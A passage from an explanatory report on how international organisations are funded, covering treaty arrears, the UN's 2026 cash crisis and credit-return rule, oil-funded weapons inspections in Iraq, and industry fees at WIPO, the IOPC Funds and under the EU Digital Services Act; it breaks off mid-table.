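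The Biological Weapons Convention was short $379,557, about a third of the year's budget. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) attributed 78.6% of the shortfall, or nearly $300,000, to Brazil, which had paid in full only once since 2001. More than a hundred countries owed less than $1,000 each. If every debtor except Brazil had paid, the convention would have received only about $81,000.

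Meanwhile, 26 countries had overpaid by a total of $322,767. The United States, the convention's largest payer, accounted for $249,491 of this, roughly an extra year's dues. The convention was operating partly on these overpayments, which in principle the UN owed back.

UN rules had always required officials to have the cash in hand before holding a meeting or renewing a contract, but for years the treaties' staff got around shortages by moving money between accounts. That became much harder in late 2015, when the UN introduced accounting software called Umoja, which ties every expense to its own budget line.

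Suppose a support unit has set aside $150,000 to pay interpreters in December but has nothing left for salaries in May. Under the old practice, it could use the interpreters' money for salaries and replace it when more dues arrived. Under Umoja, it cannot, so the staff go unpaid while the $150,000 stays in the account. The Biological Weapons Convention had no working capital fund in 2017, and its unit could not borrow from the UN's central reserves because it was not a core part of the organisation.

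The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was in the same position. Weeks before its review conference in December 2016, members did not know whether they could afford to hold it. The following March, the official due to chair their next meeting warned that the contracts of the convention's support unit would also run out at the end of April. The unit had to suspend its work in 2018 because it had no money for salaries, and members considered abolishing it.

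Members of these treaties cancelled some meetings and shortened others. The landmine treaty's annual meeting went from five days to four in 2016, the Biological Weapons Convention's from four to three in 2018, and the cluster munitions conference from three to two in 2019. Losing a day matters more for these treaties than for a large organisation, because their members do much of their joint business at one short meeting a year.

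The Umoja software was only partly to blame. The Trench, a specialist blog on disarmament, criticised its rigidity but held the members responsible for their debts. Umoja also let officials publish exactly what each member owed, with some debts going back to 2001. Informal borrowing had kept the meetings going, but it also allowed one country to build up fifteen years of arrears without anyone else noticing much difference.

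### Reserves, payment plans and smaller budgets

The treaties' members responded by sending invoices earlier, publishing lists of debts and offering payment plans to states that had fallen behind. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty also gave states more than two years in arrears lower priority for project money, but later suspended the rule. This penalty probably fell on the wrong states, because those that cannot pay their dues are often the ones that most need help carrying out a treaty.

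Members of the biological and conventional weapons treaties also agreed to base each budget on the average income of the previous three years, instead of on what states were supposed to pay. This stops deficits from growing, but it can shrink the programme for all members, including those that pay. If a treaty with a budget of 100 collects 90% of its dues every year, the rule cuts the budget to 90 in the first year, 87 in the second, 83 in the third and 78 in the fourth.

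A cash reserve is a better way to handle late payment. The Biological Weapons Convention set up a voluntary working capital fund in 2018, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did the same in 2019. Members of the landmine treaty added a 15% margin to their budget for the same purpose. These reserves can cover expenses until late dues arrive, but they do not replace dues that are never paid.

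The early results were mixed. The Biological Weapons Convention returned to a four-day meeting in 2019, the year after its reforms. But that October its chair, the French ambassador Yann Hwang, told a UN committee that four of the treaties were still going without interpreters and translated documents to save money. He said the shortage of money threatened the existence of some support units.

### What a stronger biological weapons convention would cost

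Since 2023 a working group of the Biological Weapons Convention's members has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty. The group's draft report of October 2025 would make the fourth staff post permanent and add three more, for a total of seven. The extra staff would run two new mechanisms, one for international cooperation and one for reviewing advances in science. Members would also pay for a shared online portal and for a new group on verification, which might meet for 20 days a year, compared with 15 for the present working group.

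The full cost is still unclear. In 2024, negotiators presented estimates for the two mechanisms that left out the additional staff, according to CBW Events, which publishes reports on the talks. If we assume a post in Geneva costs $200,000 a year, three more would add $600,000, over half of the 2017 budget. But that year's budget was unusually low because members had planned only one meeting, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

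None of this would pay for inspections. Under the draft, members would only keep exploring whether to create a dedicated organisation. The nearest comparison, the OPCW, has a budget of about €83 million. Moving from a support unit to an inspectorate of that size would raise the bill to more than seventy times its 2017 level.

The draft also includes some protection against late payment. Members would adopt a five-year budget with a 5% contingency, and the working capital fund would aim to hold a full year's costs. The IAEA's fund could cover fifteen days and the OPCW's about five weeks. A year's reserve is realistic because the sums are so small that one generous government could provide it. But contributions would remain voluntary, and the only consequence for a state that had not met its obligations for three years would be the offer of a payment plan. The group works by consensus, and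 a conference of all members, next due in 2027, must approve its recommendations.

### The UN runs short too

The UN's regular budget is about three thousand times larger than the Biological Weapons Convention's was in 2017, but it nearly ran out of cash in 2026. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.6 billion. A senior official said in May 2026 that the remaining cash would last until mid-August, about when Grossi expected the IAEA's to run out. In the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026), Britain's representative pointed out that her country paid within 30 days, and China's complained about the largest contributor. China still owed $428 million for the year at the start of July.

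Countries that had paid their dues bore some of the cost. The UN owed about $483 million to governments that had supplied equipment for peacekeeping missions. Many of these countries are poor, and Uruguay's delegate said they were in effect financing peacekeeping themselves. The Secretariat, which also supports newer bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, had been restricting its spending since January.

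These savings created another problem because the rule described earlier required the UN to return unspent money even if it had never received it. In the following example, an organisation has a budget of 100. Member A owes 22 and pays nothing, while the other members pay the remaining 78. Officials spend only 75 because they fear running out of money. The example credits the unspent amount to members on the next year's bills, though the UN takes longer to do this.

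| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 78 | 78 |
| Spent | 75 | 75 |
| Credits returned to members | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Part that reduces A's debt | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Part that reduces the others' next bills | 19.5 | 2.3 |
| Collected the next year, if A again pays nothing | 58.5 | 75.7 |
| Available the next year, including the 3 left over | 61.5 | 78.7 |

Under the old rule, the organisation compares its spending with the approved budget and finds 25 unspent, even though it holds only 3. It takes 19.5 off the other members' next bills, which leaves it only 61.5 to spend the next year. If it spends all of that, its accounts show another 38.5 unspent. The other members then pay only 48 in the third year, so one member's refusal to pay 22 has cut the organisation's income by more than half.

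The UN's actual figures follow the same pattern. In early 2026, it credited $227 million to members and deducted another $72 million from the debts of those in arrears, according to Global Policy Forum. The $72 million is 24% of the combined total, close to the 22% assessment rate of the United States, which was by far the largest debtor.

### How the new rule works

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to try a different method for four years. The UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), a draft from that day, separates credits that are backed by cash from those that are not. The UN must still return income above the budgeted amount, money set aside for past commitments that it later cancelled, and dues that it collected but did not spend. In the example, it would return only the unspent dues, which come to 3.

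Officials record the other 22 in separate accounts. In PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, described it as a debt to the members that the UN will pay only when the missing dues arrive.

When A finally pays, the effect depends on that year's other income. The UN adds up everything it receives, including old debts, and returns only the amount above the current year's assessment. If A settles its old debt but skips its new bill, the organisation can use the money to fill the new gap. If all members, including A, have paid their new bills, it must return the late money to them, and A gets its share. A has then paid a net 16.5 for the first year, or 22% of the 75 the organisation spent.

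A large member can therefore still force the UN to spend less by withholding money, and if it pays later, it owes only its share of the reduced programme. The new method mainly stops the damage from growing each year.

The change also leaves the UN with much more cash. Ramanathan had expected the UN to return $1.5 billion within a year across the regular, peacekeeping and tribunal budgets. Under the new method, he expected it to return about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026). Without the change, some peacekeeping missions would have had to operate on 60% to 65% of their original budgets.

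The $1.2 billion difference comes largely from members that pay. The old rule gave them a discount whenever another member defaulted, and they gave up savings by agreeing to change it. In the example, the discount falls from 19.5 to 2.3. Britain had also warned that a new method might have unintended effects on how promptly members pay.

Russia wanted the text to recognise that sanctions can block a country's bank transfers, so the draft has officials list such cases separately and use those countries' credits to offset the payments they could not make. This seems fair to a government that has tried to pay, though outsiders may find it hard to tell which governments have tried.

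Eugene Chen, an independent UN analyst, told PassBlue that the change leaves the main problem unsolved because the United States now practises "a la carte financing". He wants the UN to find a way to keep working without US money and without rewarding the United States for withholding it. The Assembly plans to decide in the session that begins in September 2028 whether to continue the trial.

### Paying just enough to keep a vote

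By 1 July 2026 the United States had paid $160 million of its $767 million regular budget bill for the year, and it still owed large sums from earlier years. It then paid $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and $725 million for the regular budget on 15 September. The Straits Times' *US pays $926 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) gives the regular budget payment in Singapore dollars in its headline. A UN spokesman said the United States was no longer at risk of losing its General Assembly vote in 2027.

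The United States still owed the UN $4.26 billion at the end of September, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a Congressional Research Service report. Part of the peacekeeping debt exists because Congress caps US payments below the country's assessed rate.

The size of the September payments suggests that keeping its vote mattered to the United States. The limit for losing a vote is two years' dues, or about $4.4 billion for the United States across the regular and peacekeeping budgets. This is a rough estimate from the assessment rates, because peacekeeping bills arrive at different times of year. The United States owed about $5.1 billion before the payments, which seem to have brought its debt slightly below the limit.

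The timing may have other explanations. The US fiscal year was about to end, and the country often pays in the autumn. A US official had also said in August that payments would depend on further UN reforms. The calendar does not explain the size of the payment, but the demand for reforms might, since a government that wanted both its vote and some leverage would pay only enough to keep the vote.

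The United States also made a partial payment to the World Meteorological Organization that autumn, which preserved its vote there. This payment and those that followed the Helms-Biden Act form a fairly consistent record of Washington paying when it is about to lose a vote it wants to keep.

The sanction is much less effective at securing an organisation's cash, since a member can stay just below the limit indefinitely. The limit also affects large and small debtors very differently. In January 2026 Venezuela had lost its vote over arrears of $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026), while the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget and could still vote.

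## Iraq: inspections paid for from the inspected state's oil

All the organisations described so far have to wait for governments to send them money. In Iraq, the UN Security Council paid for weapons inspections by taking a share of the country's oil revenue before the Iraqi government could access it. The deductions began in December 1996, more than five years after the inspections.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear work. The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), led at first by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, to handle the rest.

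### A debt that Iraq would not pay

In June 1991 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 699*, which made Iraq liable for the full cost of its own disarmament and encouraged other governments to help in cash and in kind. Their help was necessary because Iraq was under an oil embargo and did not want to pay.

Later that year the Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months. Buyers would have to pay into an escrow account controlled by the UN, which would spend the money on food and medicine for Iraqis, compensation for victims of the invasion, and inspections. *Resolution 705* (1991) limited the compensation to 30% of the value of Iraq's oil exports. Iraq refused these terms, and the offer lapsed in March 1992.

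In *Resolution 778* (1992), the Council then required governments that had frozen the proceeds of certain Iraqi oil sales to transfer them to the escrow account. The transfers were technically loans, to be repaid with interest from Iraq's future oil exports. Creditors could not seize money in the account. Governments could say which UN activities they wanted the money to support, so they could to some extent earmark Iraq's funds.

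No government had to transfer more than $200 million, or more than half of the total from all governments. The second limit worked like a matching grant, since the United States could hold back money until others contributed. By June 1994 the account had received $255.7 million, according to a list in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament. The United States had provided $124.0 million, or 48%, followed by Saudi Arabia with $70.6 million and Kuwait with $22.0 million.

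Only part of this money went to inspections. The *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) shows where UNSCOM's cash had come from by the end of that year.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, through the escrow account | $30.0 million |
| Various countries, through the escrow account | $16.6 million |
| Direct gifts from the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Britain | $4.9 million |
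| Loans from Japan and the United States | $4.5 million |
| **Total** | **$56.1 million** |

More than half of the cash came from Saudi Arabia, which had reason to fear Iraq's weapons. Deseret News' *U.N. Panel with Important Task of Watching Iraq Is Nearly Broke* (1993) attributed the Saudis' generosity partly to gratitude that the coalition had kept Iraq from invading their country too. Iraq had paid nothing voluntarily. UNSCOM expected to spend all $56.1 million by the end of the year, and in December it had about $1 million left, enough to last until mid-January. It needed another $35 million for 1994, including $9.3 million to remove nuclear fuel from Iraq.

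In a Yale-UN Oral History interview (2001), Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman for the inspectors, recalled that Ekéus had expected only to run the organisation but spent much of his time raising money. UNSCOM eventually received about $60 million from the Iraqi assets that the United States had transferred. When that ran out, it relied mainly on cash from the Gulf states until oil revenue arrived.

### Borrowed staff and aircraft

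UNSCOM's cash spending was about a third of what the inspections cost. According to the United Nations, it spent $25 million to $30 million a year, while the staff, aircraft and equipment that governments provided were worth about twice as much. The full cost was therefore around $75 million to $90 million a year. Germany's contribution, mostly aircraft and their crews, was worth almost $30 million by the end of 1993, though $17.5 million of that was an advance that UNSCOM had to repay. American U-2 spy planes had flown 186 missions for the inspectors by then.

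UNSCOM had no budget of its own, as Responsible Statecraft (2023) pointed out in a review of Ekéus's book. In December 1993 it had 135 posts but fully paid for only 50 of them. Governments lent it the other staff for three to twelve months at a time. An inspector from the British army, for example, stayed on the army's payroll and received about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs, according to Buchanan.

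Borrowing staff and equipment from governments let UNSCOM work quickly. If it needed someone to interpret aerial photographs for six months, it asked a government to send one. It could get computers the same way. Buchanan said that buying even a photocopier through the UN took six months. A new inspectorate with urgent work and no reliable income would find it hard to give up borrowing.

But UNSCOM could borrow experts only from governments that had suitable people and were willing to lend them. Some governments could not afford to, and Buchanan acknowledged a bias towards Western, English-speaking teams. China did not offer any experts until Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekéus in 1997. Like the IAEA's cost-free experts, most of UNSCOM's inspectors were paid by their own governments. This arrangement was riskier in Iraq because some of those governments were also prepared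 to bomb the country.

### How oil revenue reached the inspectors

In 1995 the Council made Iraq another offer, resolution 986, which became known as the oil-for-food programme. Iraq rejected it at first, as the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* recounts. In May 1996 it signed an agreement with the UN on how the programme would work, which PA-X (1996), a database of peace agreements, reproduces. Exports began that December. The money moved in four steps:

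1. Iraq chose a buyer for its oil and agreed a contract under UN oversight.
2. The buyer paid the UN's escrow account instead of the Iraqi government.
3. The UN divided the payment according to fixed percentages.
4. Iraq ordered food, medicine and other permitted goods, and the UN paid the suppliers.

Blanchard (2006), in *Iraq*, notes that the account held all the oil revenue that Iraq legally earned under the programme. In the programme's early years, a sale worth $100 million was divided roughly like this:

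| Use | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for victims of the invasion | 30% | $30.0 million |
| The UN's costs of running the programme | 2.2% | $2.2 million |
| Weapons inspections | 0.8% | $0.8 million |
| Humanitarian supplies and other costs | 67% | $67.0 million |

The inspectors' 0.8% was set to cover UNSCOM's cash costs, which were $15 million to $16 million every six months. The Council originally planned to let Iraq export about $2 billion of oil over the same period, and 0.8% of that is $16 million.

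The Council later let Iraq sell more oil but did not change the percentage, so UNSCOM began receiving much more than it spent. If exports reached $6 billion in six months, the inspectors' share would be $48 million, three times what they needed. A fixed sum that rose with inflation would have matched their costs better.

Most of the money set aside for inspections must have gone unspent. Figures from the Heritage Foundation imply that Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil through the programme, and the inspectors' 0.8% share of that is roughly $515 million. At UNSCOM's rate of spending, a little over six years of inspections would have cost less than $190 million, though the real cost was probably higher when inspections were at their busiest.

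The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and did not return until November 2002. Their income continued because it depended on oil sales rather than on the number of inspections. This was wasteful, but it let the UN keep a trained team ready for almost four years without asking any government for money. The IAEA's members, by contrast, have limited its budget while its work has grown.

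### Hiring inspectors directly

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made its accusations much harder to dismiss. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* says that UNMOVIC's staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees, and that oil revenue paid for their work. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return. Clare Short, then a British cabinet minister, later wrote that these arrangements "excluded spies", according to a passage from her memoir quoted by the website 911plus.

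Paying inspectors directly removed an obvious conflict of interest. An officer on a six-month loan to UNSCOM would soon return to an employer that controlled their next posting and might ask what they had seen. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, so they had less reason to please their own governments. UNMOVIC could also hire qualified people whose governments could not afford to lend them. But a UN employee can still pass secrets to a government, and UNMOVIC still needed governments to tell it where to look.

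Oil revenue made it possible to hire staff on long contracts. UNSCOM could hardly have offered such contracts in December 1993, when it had only enough cash for a few weeks. An inspectorate that wants its own staff needs an income it can count on for at least as long as their contracts last.

UNMOVIC had less than four months in Iraq before the invasion of March 2003. In that time it found that one type of Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the permitted range, and it had dozens of them destroyed. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its chemical or biological weapons programmes, although the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq had. This is some evidence that UNMOVIC was independent, though that may be due as much to its leaders as to how it paid its staff.

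### How far the case applies elsewhere

Iraq's legal obligation to pay produced no money by itself. For almost five years Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms, and the Council could use only Iraqi assets held abroad. The escrow account worked once Iraq wanted the revenue badly enough to accept the deductions. Even then, Iraq could have cut the inspectors' income by stopping its oil exports, although the inspectors had a growing surplus that would have sustained their work for years.

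The Council could impose these terms because Iraq had just lost a war and no permanent member vetoed them, although China abstained on the transfer of frozen assets, which it considered unnecessarily extraordinary. The Council could not impose such terms on the United States, China or any other permanent member, since each could veto the resolution. The possessor-pays rule for chemical weapons is less coercive because states accept it when they join the convention. Levies also usually depend on at least some cooperation from the industries that pay them.

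It was also unusually easy to collect money from oil sales. Oil left Iraq in large shipments, and foreign buyers who wanted to trade legally had to pay the UN. The inspectors received nothing from the oil Iraq smuggled out. A similar charge on another product would work only if the collector could monitor sales and buyers had good reason not to avoid the charge.

Even under these conditions, Iraq corrupted the programme. The UN set up the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, to investigate. According to the Heritage Foundation's summary of the committee's findings, Saddam Hussein's government collected about $1.8 billion illegally. Oil buyers paid $228.8 million of this as surcharges on top of the price they paid to the UN, and suppliers of humanitarian goods paid the other $1.55 billion. A supplier could, for example, charge the escrow account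 $1.1 million for goods worth $1 million and secretly pay the extra $100,000 to Iraq.

This hardly affected the inspectors' income. If the surcharges had gone through the escrow account, the inspectors' 0.8% share would have been only $1.8 million, and the kickbacks came out of money for humanitarian supplies. The greater danger to inspections was political. Iraq could choose its buyers, and it favoured companies from countries it considered friendly, especially members of the Security Council. Russian companies bought 30% of the oil, worth about $19.3 billion. It is hard to prove that these contracts changed any government's vote, but they gave Iraq a way to reward the governments that supervised the inspectors. The UN could have prevented this by choosing the buyers itself or auctioning the oil.

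Iraq also paid for the investigation. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the Council had spent $30 million on it from the account for running the programme, despite Baghdad's protests.

### The unspent money

In early 2005 Iraq's new government called the UN's inspectors irrelevant and asked the Council to return some $400 million in oil revenue still in a UN account, RFE/RL reported. Much of that was probably money the inspectors had not spent. UNMOVIC lasted another two years, although its inspectors had not worked in Iraq since the invasion.

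Meanwhile, the Council let Iraq use some of the money the UN had taken from it for UNMOVIC's weapons inspections to pay its debts to international organisations. In June 2005 it approved a transfer of $20.3 million for Iraq's UN dues, including those for peacekeeping and international tribunals, according to the UN Information Service (2005). That November it sent another $2.2 million, plus about €226,000, to the IAEA, settling Iraq's arrears there, as UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency* reported. In May 2007 it approved €1.85 million for Iraq's arrears to the UN's industrial development agency, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of Funds from Escrow Account of Monitoring Body* (2007).

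The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007, with Russia abstaining. It gave the Secretary-General three months to transfer all uncommitted money in UNMOVIC's account to the Development Fund for Iraq, which held oil revenue for the Iraqi government (United Nations, 2007). The UN had already sent that fund $185 million from the programme's accounts during 2006, according to its auditors' report (United Nations, 2007). In June 2008, more than five years after the last inspection, the Secretary-General presented a final report on UNMOVIC's closure, including its finances (Security Council Report, 2008).

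## Organisations funded by fees and levies on an industry

The UN could take a share of Iraq's oil revenue because Iraq had lost a war. Some international bodies instead charge companies under ordinary law. Two of them, one dealing with patents and the other with oil spills, get almost all their income this way and have largely avoided the cash shortages that hit the IAEA and the OPCW in 2026. A climate fund and the European Union have both had problems with charging an industry.

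### Patent and trademark fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, helps inventors and companies protect their work in many countries at once. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor can file one international application and decide later where to seek patents. The Madrid System does something similar for trademarks and the Hague System for industrial designs. According to WIPO (2026), fees for these services provided 95% of its income in 2024 and 2025, and patent fees alone provided 76%.

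Inventors usually pay through the patent office where they file, which passes the money on to WIPO. If an inventor doesn't pay, the application counts as withdrawn under the treaty, so WIPO rarely has to pursue unpaid fees.

This income has been very steady. The table combines figures from WIPO's *Annual Financial Report and Financial Statements* with the totals for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Patent fees (million Swiss francs) | Trademark fees (million Swiss francs) |
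|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 358.6 | 76.2 |
| 2021 | 361.8 | 82.4 |
| 2022 | 380.8 | 85.3 |
| 2023 | 368.6 | 84.6 |
| 2024 | 371.1 | 83.3 |
| 2025 | 371.3 | 86.6 |

The largest fall in patent income was about 3%, in 2023, and exchange rates caused nearly all of it. Applicants pay in several currencies, while WIPO keeps its accounts in Swiss francs.

Advance payment also protects WIPO from a sudden fall in patent applications. WIPO counts a patent fee as income only when it publishes the application, and at the end of 2024 about 206,400 applications were awaiting publication. Their fees came to 291 million francs, more than nine months of patent income, and applicants had already paid most of that. Over 2024 and 2025, patent applications were 6.9% below WIPO's forecast, but patent income was only 0.2% below. A lasting fall in applications would eventually reduce WIPO's income, but WIPO would have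 time to adjust.

WIPO's members still pay assessed contributions, which came to 36.5 million francs over the two years. Its operating surplus for the same period was 144.1 million francs, so it would have covered its costs even if no government had paid.

WIPO also has large reserves. Its members want it to hold at least a quarter of its two-year spending, or about six months' worth. At the end of 2025 its net assets were 884.3 million francs, more than it had spent in the previous two years. Much of this was in long-term investments, and its ready cash would have covered 65 days of spending, more than four times as long as the IAEA's working capital fund could cover.

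Patent applicants pay for more than the service they use. WIPO's *Report by the External Auditor on the Financial Statements* (2026) shows that the patent system made a surplus of 100.9 million francs in 2025. WIPO used 15.7 million of it to support activities that members' contributions are supposed to fund, and another 6.9 million to cover a deficit in the Hague System. The auditors noted that WIPO increasingly depends on its profitable services. This arrangement works as long as patent applicants accept the fees, but a drop in patent applications would also affect work that has little to do with patents.

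### A charge on each tonne of oil

When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner's insurer pays for the damage up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), based in London, compensate victims whose losses exceed that limit. They have paid out £823 million since 1978, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The money comes from companies that receive oil by sea. IOPC Funds (2025) explains how the main fund, the 1992 Fund, calculates their bills:

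1. Each member state reports which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil in a year, and how much each received.
2. Member states decide how much money the fund needs.
3. The fund divides that amount by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne.
4. It bills each company directly, and the company pays the fund.

A government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay on its companies' behalf, but it must use its own law to make the companies pay.

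The fund charges separately for its general costs and for each major spill. The table shows what a company would have owed on 1 March 2026 if it had received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years.

| Purpose | Total charge | Year of oil receipts | Rate per tonne | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General costs | £8.0 million | 2024 | 0.55p | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, Netherlands, 2018 | £6.5 million | 2017 | 0.42p | £42,006 |
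| *Princess Empress* spill, Philippines, 2023 | £5.0 million | 2022 | 0.35p | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, Singapore, 2024 | £15.0 million | 2023 | 1.04p | £104,126 |
| **Total** | **£34.5 million** | | **2.36p** | **£236,073** |

The charge is less than three pence on a tonne of oil worth hundreds of pounds, so companies have little reason to avoid it. They also can't reduce their bill for a spill by importing less afterwards, because the fund bases the bill on the oil they received in the year before the spill.

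The fund's income varies a lot, mostly because its needs vary. It charged nothing for general costs in four of the years between 1999 and 2020. The sinking of the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002 led to a single charge of £75 million. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, the fund collected £118 million and later returned £51.2 million that it did not need.

A fall in oil shipments doesn't reduce the fund's income either. Its figures imply that companies received about 14% less oil in 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, than in 2018. Members still set one of the largest general charges in the fund's history, £12.2 million, based on the 2020 receipts, and each company paid a higher rate per tonne. The calculation doesn't use the price of oil.

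### When governments do not report the oil

The 1992 Fund can bill companies only if it knows who they are and how much oil they received. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had not submitted all their reports. The Dominican Republic had sent none in 26 years of membership, and Syria none in 16.

These gaps cost less than the number of missing states might suggest. The IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) estimated that the reports received by October covered 97% of the expected oil. Many of the missing states probably had nothing to declare. Saint Lucia, which had ten years of reports outstanding, received about 648,000 tonnes of oil in 2024. At that year's general rate, its bill would be less than £3,600.

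Members have nevertheless tightened the rules. Since 2016 the fund has delayed compensation to governments that are two years behind with their reports, or whose companies are two years behind with their payments. It still pays fishermen, hotels and other private victims in those countries. Governments that break their obligations can also lose the right to sit on the fund's executive committee. Since 2023 the fund's director has been able to bill companies from estimates, and in 2025 the staff began systematically comparing governments' reports with commercial trade data. Panama and Senegal both submitted years of missing reports in 2025.

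At the end of that year, the delay in compensation applied to 16 states. In five of them, including Panama and Russia, companies had old unpaid bills, according to the IOPC Funds' *Unreported oil* (2026). The delay could matter to Russia because two tankers, *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, spilled oil there in 2024.

In November 2025 members agreed on further measures for cases where a government's failure to report costs the fund money. One delegation objected that the fund's treaties did not allow it to delay valid claims (IOPC Funds, 2025). Another warned against slowing compensation to developing countries and small islands. Members promised to decide each case separately. Withholding a benefit is a stronger penalty than taking away a vote, but when the benefit is help after a disaster, withholding it harms the people affected.

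Sanctions prevent some companies from paying. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reported that Iran had asked for leniency for countries under sanctions and that the IOPC Funds had waived interest Iran owed. Even so, companies had paid 98% of the contributions due to the 1992 Fund by the end of 2025. The fund also keeps a reserve for late payments and sudden claims, which members raised to £19 million for 2026, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

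This record does not show how the system would cope with a hostile major power. The United States is not a member, and in China the treaty applies only to Hong Kong. India received the largest share of the oil in 2024, at 17%, followed by Japan and South Korea at about 10% each.

### Ships and satellites

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, bills its members largely by fleet size. Countries such as Panama and Liberia, where shipowners often register their vessels, therefore owe far more than they would if bills depended only on the size of their economies. They can recover the money from the fees they charge shipowners for registration.

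But the IMO's bill still goes to a government, which can pay late even if shipowners have paid on time. A member that is a year behind loses its vote unless the others waive the penalty. If owners move their ships to another country's register, that country is billed for them instead, but the total stays the same because members approve the budget first.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) charges for handling satellite filings. A government submits the orbit and radio frequencies that an operator plans to use, and the ITU checks and publishes them so that satellites do not interfere with each other. If nobody pays the fee, the ITU can cancel the filing, and an operator about to spend hundreds of millions on a satellite may lose its place in the queue for those frequencies.

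As with WIPO's patent fees, the penalty for not paying falls directly on the user that wants the service. But the ITU's charges cover only about a fifth of its budget. Member states and other members pay most of the rest, and Curl notes that the ITU can suspend technical assistance to those that fall behind on their payments.

### A share of carbon credits

Governments set up the Adaptation Fund under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to help developing countries cope with climate change. They tried to avoid making it rely on donors. The treaty also created the Clean Development Mechanism, under which projects in developing countries, such as wind farms, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought these credits to meet their emissions limits.

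The Fund received 2% of the credits from most projects, which the World Bank sold on its behalf. Collection was almost perfect because the mechanism's registry set aside the Fund's share before the project's owner received anything, so owners could not withhold or delay payment.

The funding was vulnerable to changes in the price of credits, which fell from around €20 in mid-2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. A recession had reduced industrial emissions in Europe, so companies there needed fewer credits, while projects kept producing more. The European Union, whose companies were the main buyers, also restricted which credits they could use after 2012.

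Suppose a project earned a million credits, of which the Fund received 20,000.

| Price of a credit | Value of the Fund's 2% share | Share needed to raise €400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €20.00 | €400,000 | 2% |
| €5.00 | €100,000 | 8% |
| €0.50 | €10,000 | 80% |

The Fund raised roughly $200 million in total from credits, most of it before the collapse. Afterwards, it had to depend mainly on voluntary contributions from governments.

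A fixed charge in euros would not have solved the problem. At 40 cents per credit, it would have raised the same €400,000 at any price, but once credits sold for 50 cents, it would have taken most of their value. Many owners would probably have stopped applying for them. The oil fund can raise its rate when shipments fall because its charge is tiny compared with the value of the oil and countries keep importing oil in bad years.

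A reserve would have helped for a while. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) studied nine international funds, including the Adaptation Fund, and recommended keeping enough cash for twelve months of payments. That would cover a temporary fall in prices, but credit prices stayed low for years. The Fund needed a second source of income that did not depend on the carbon market, and governments had not arranged one in advance.

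### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and other risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them an annual fee to cover the cost (SCL, *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees*, 2025). Of all these charges, this one most resembles paying for an inspectorate, because the companies pay the body that checks whether they obey the law.

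The Commission starts with its estimated costs and divides them according to each platform's average number of monthly users:

*Fee before the cap = supervision costs × (the platform's users ÷ the users of all supervised platforms)*

It also adjusts for platforms that came under supervision partway through the year. The Act caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, although Insurance Journal (2025) described 0.05% as the fee itself. A company that made a loss pays nothing, and the others cover its share.

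Here is how that works if supervision costs €60 million and there are three platforms, each owned by a different company.

| Platform | Monthly users | Company's net income | Maximum fee | Fee before the cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €30 million | €36 million |
| B | 200 million | €50 billion | €25 million | €20 million | €24 million |
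| C | 100 million | Loss | €0 | €10 million | €0 |

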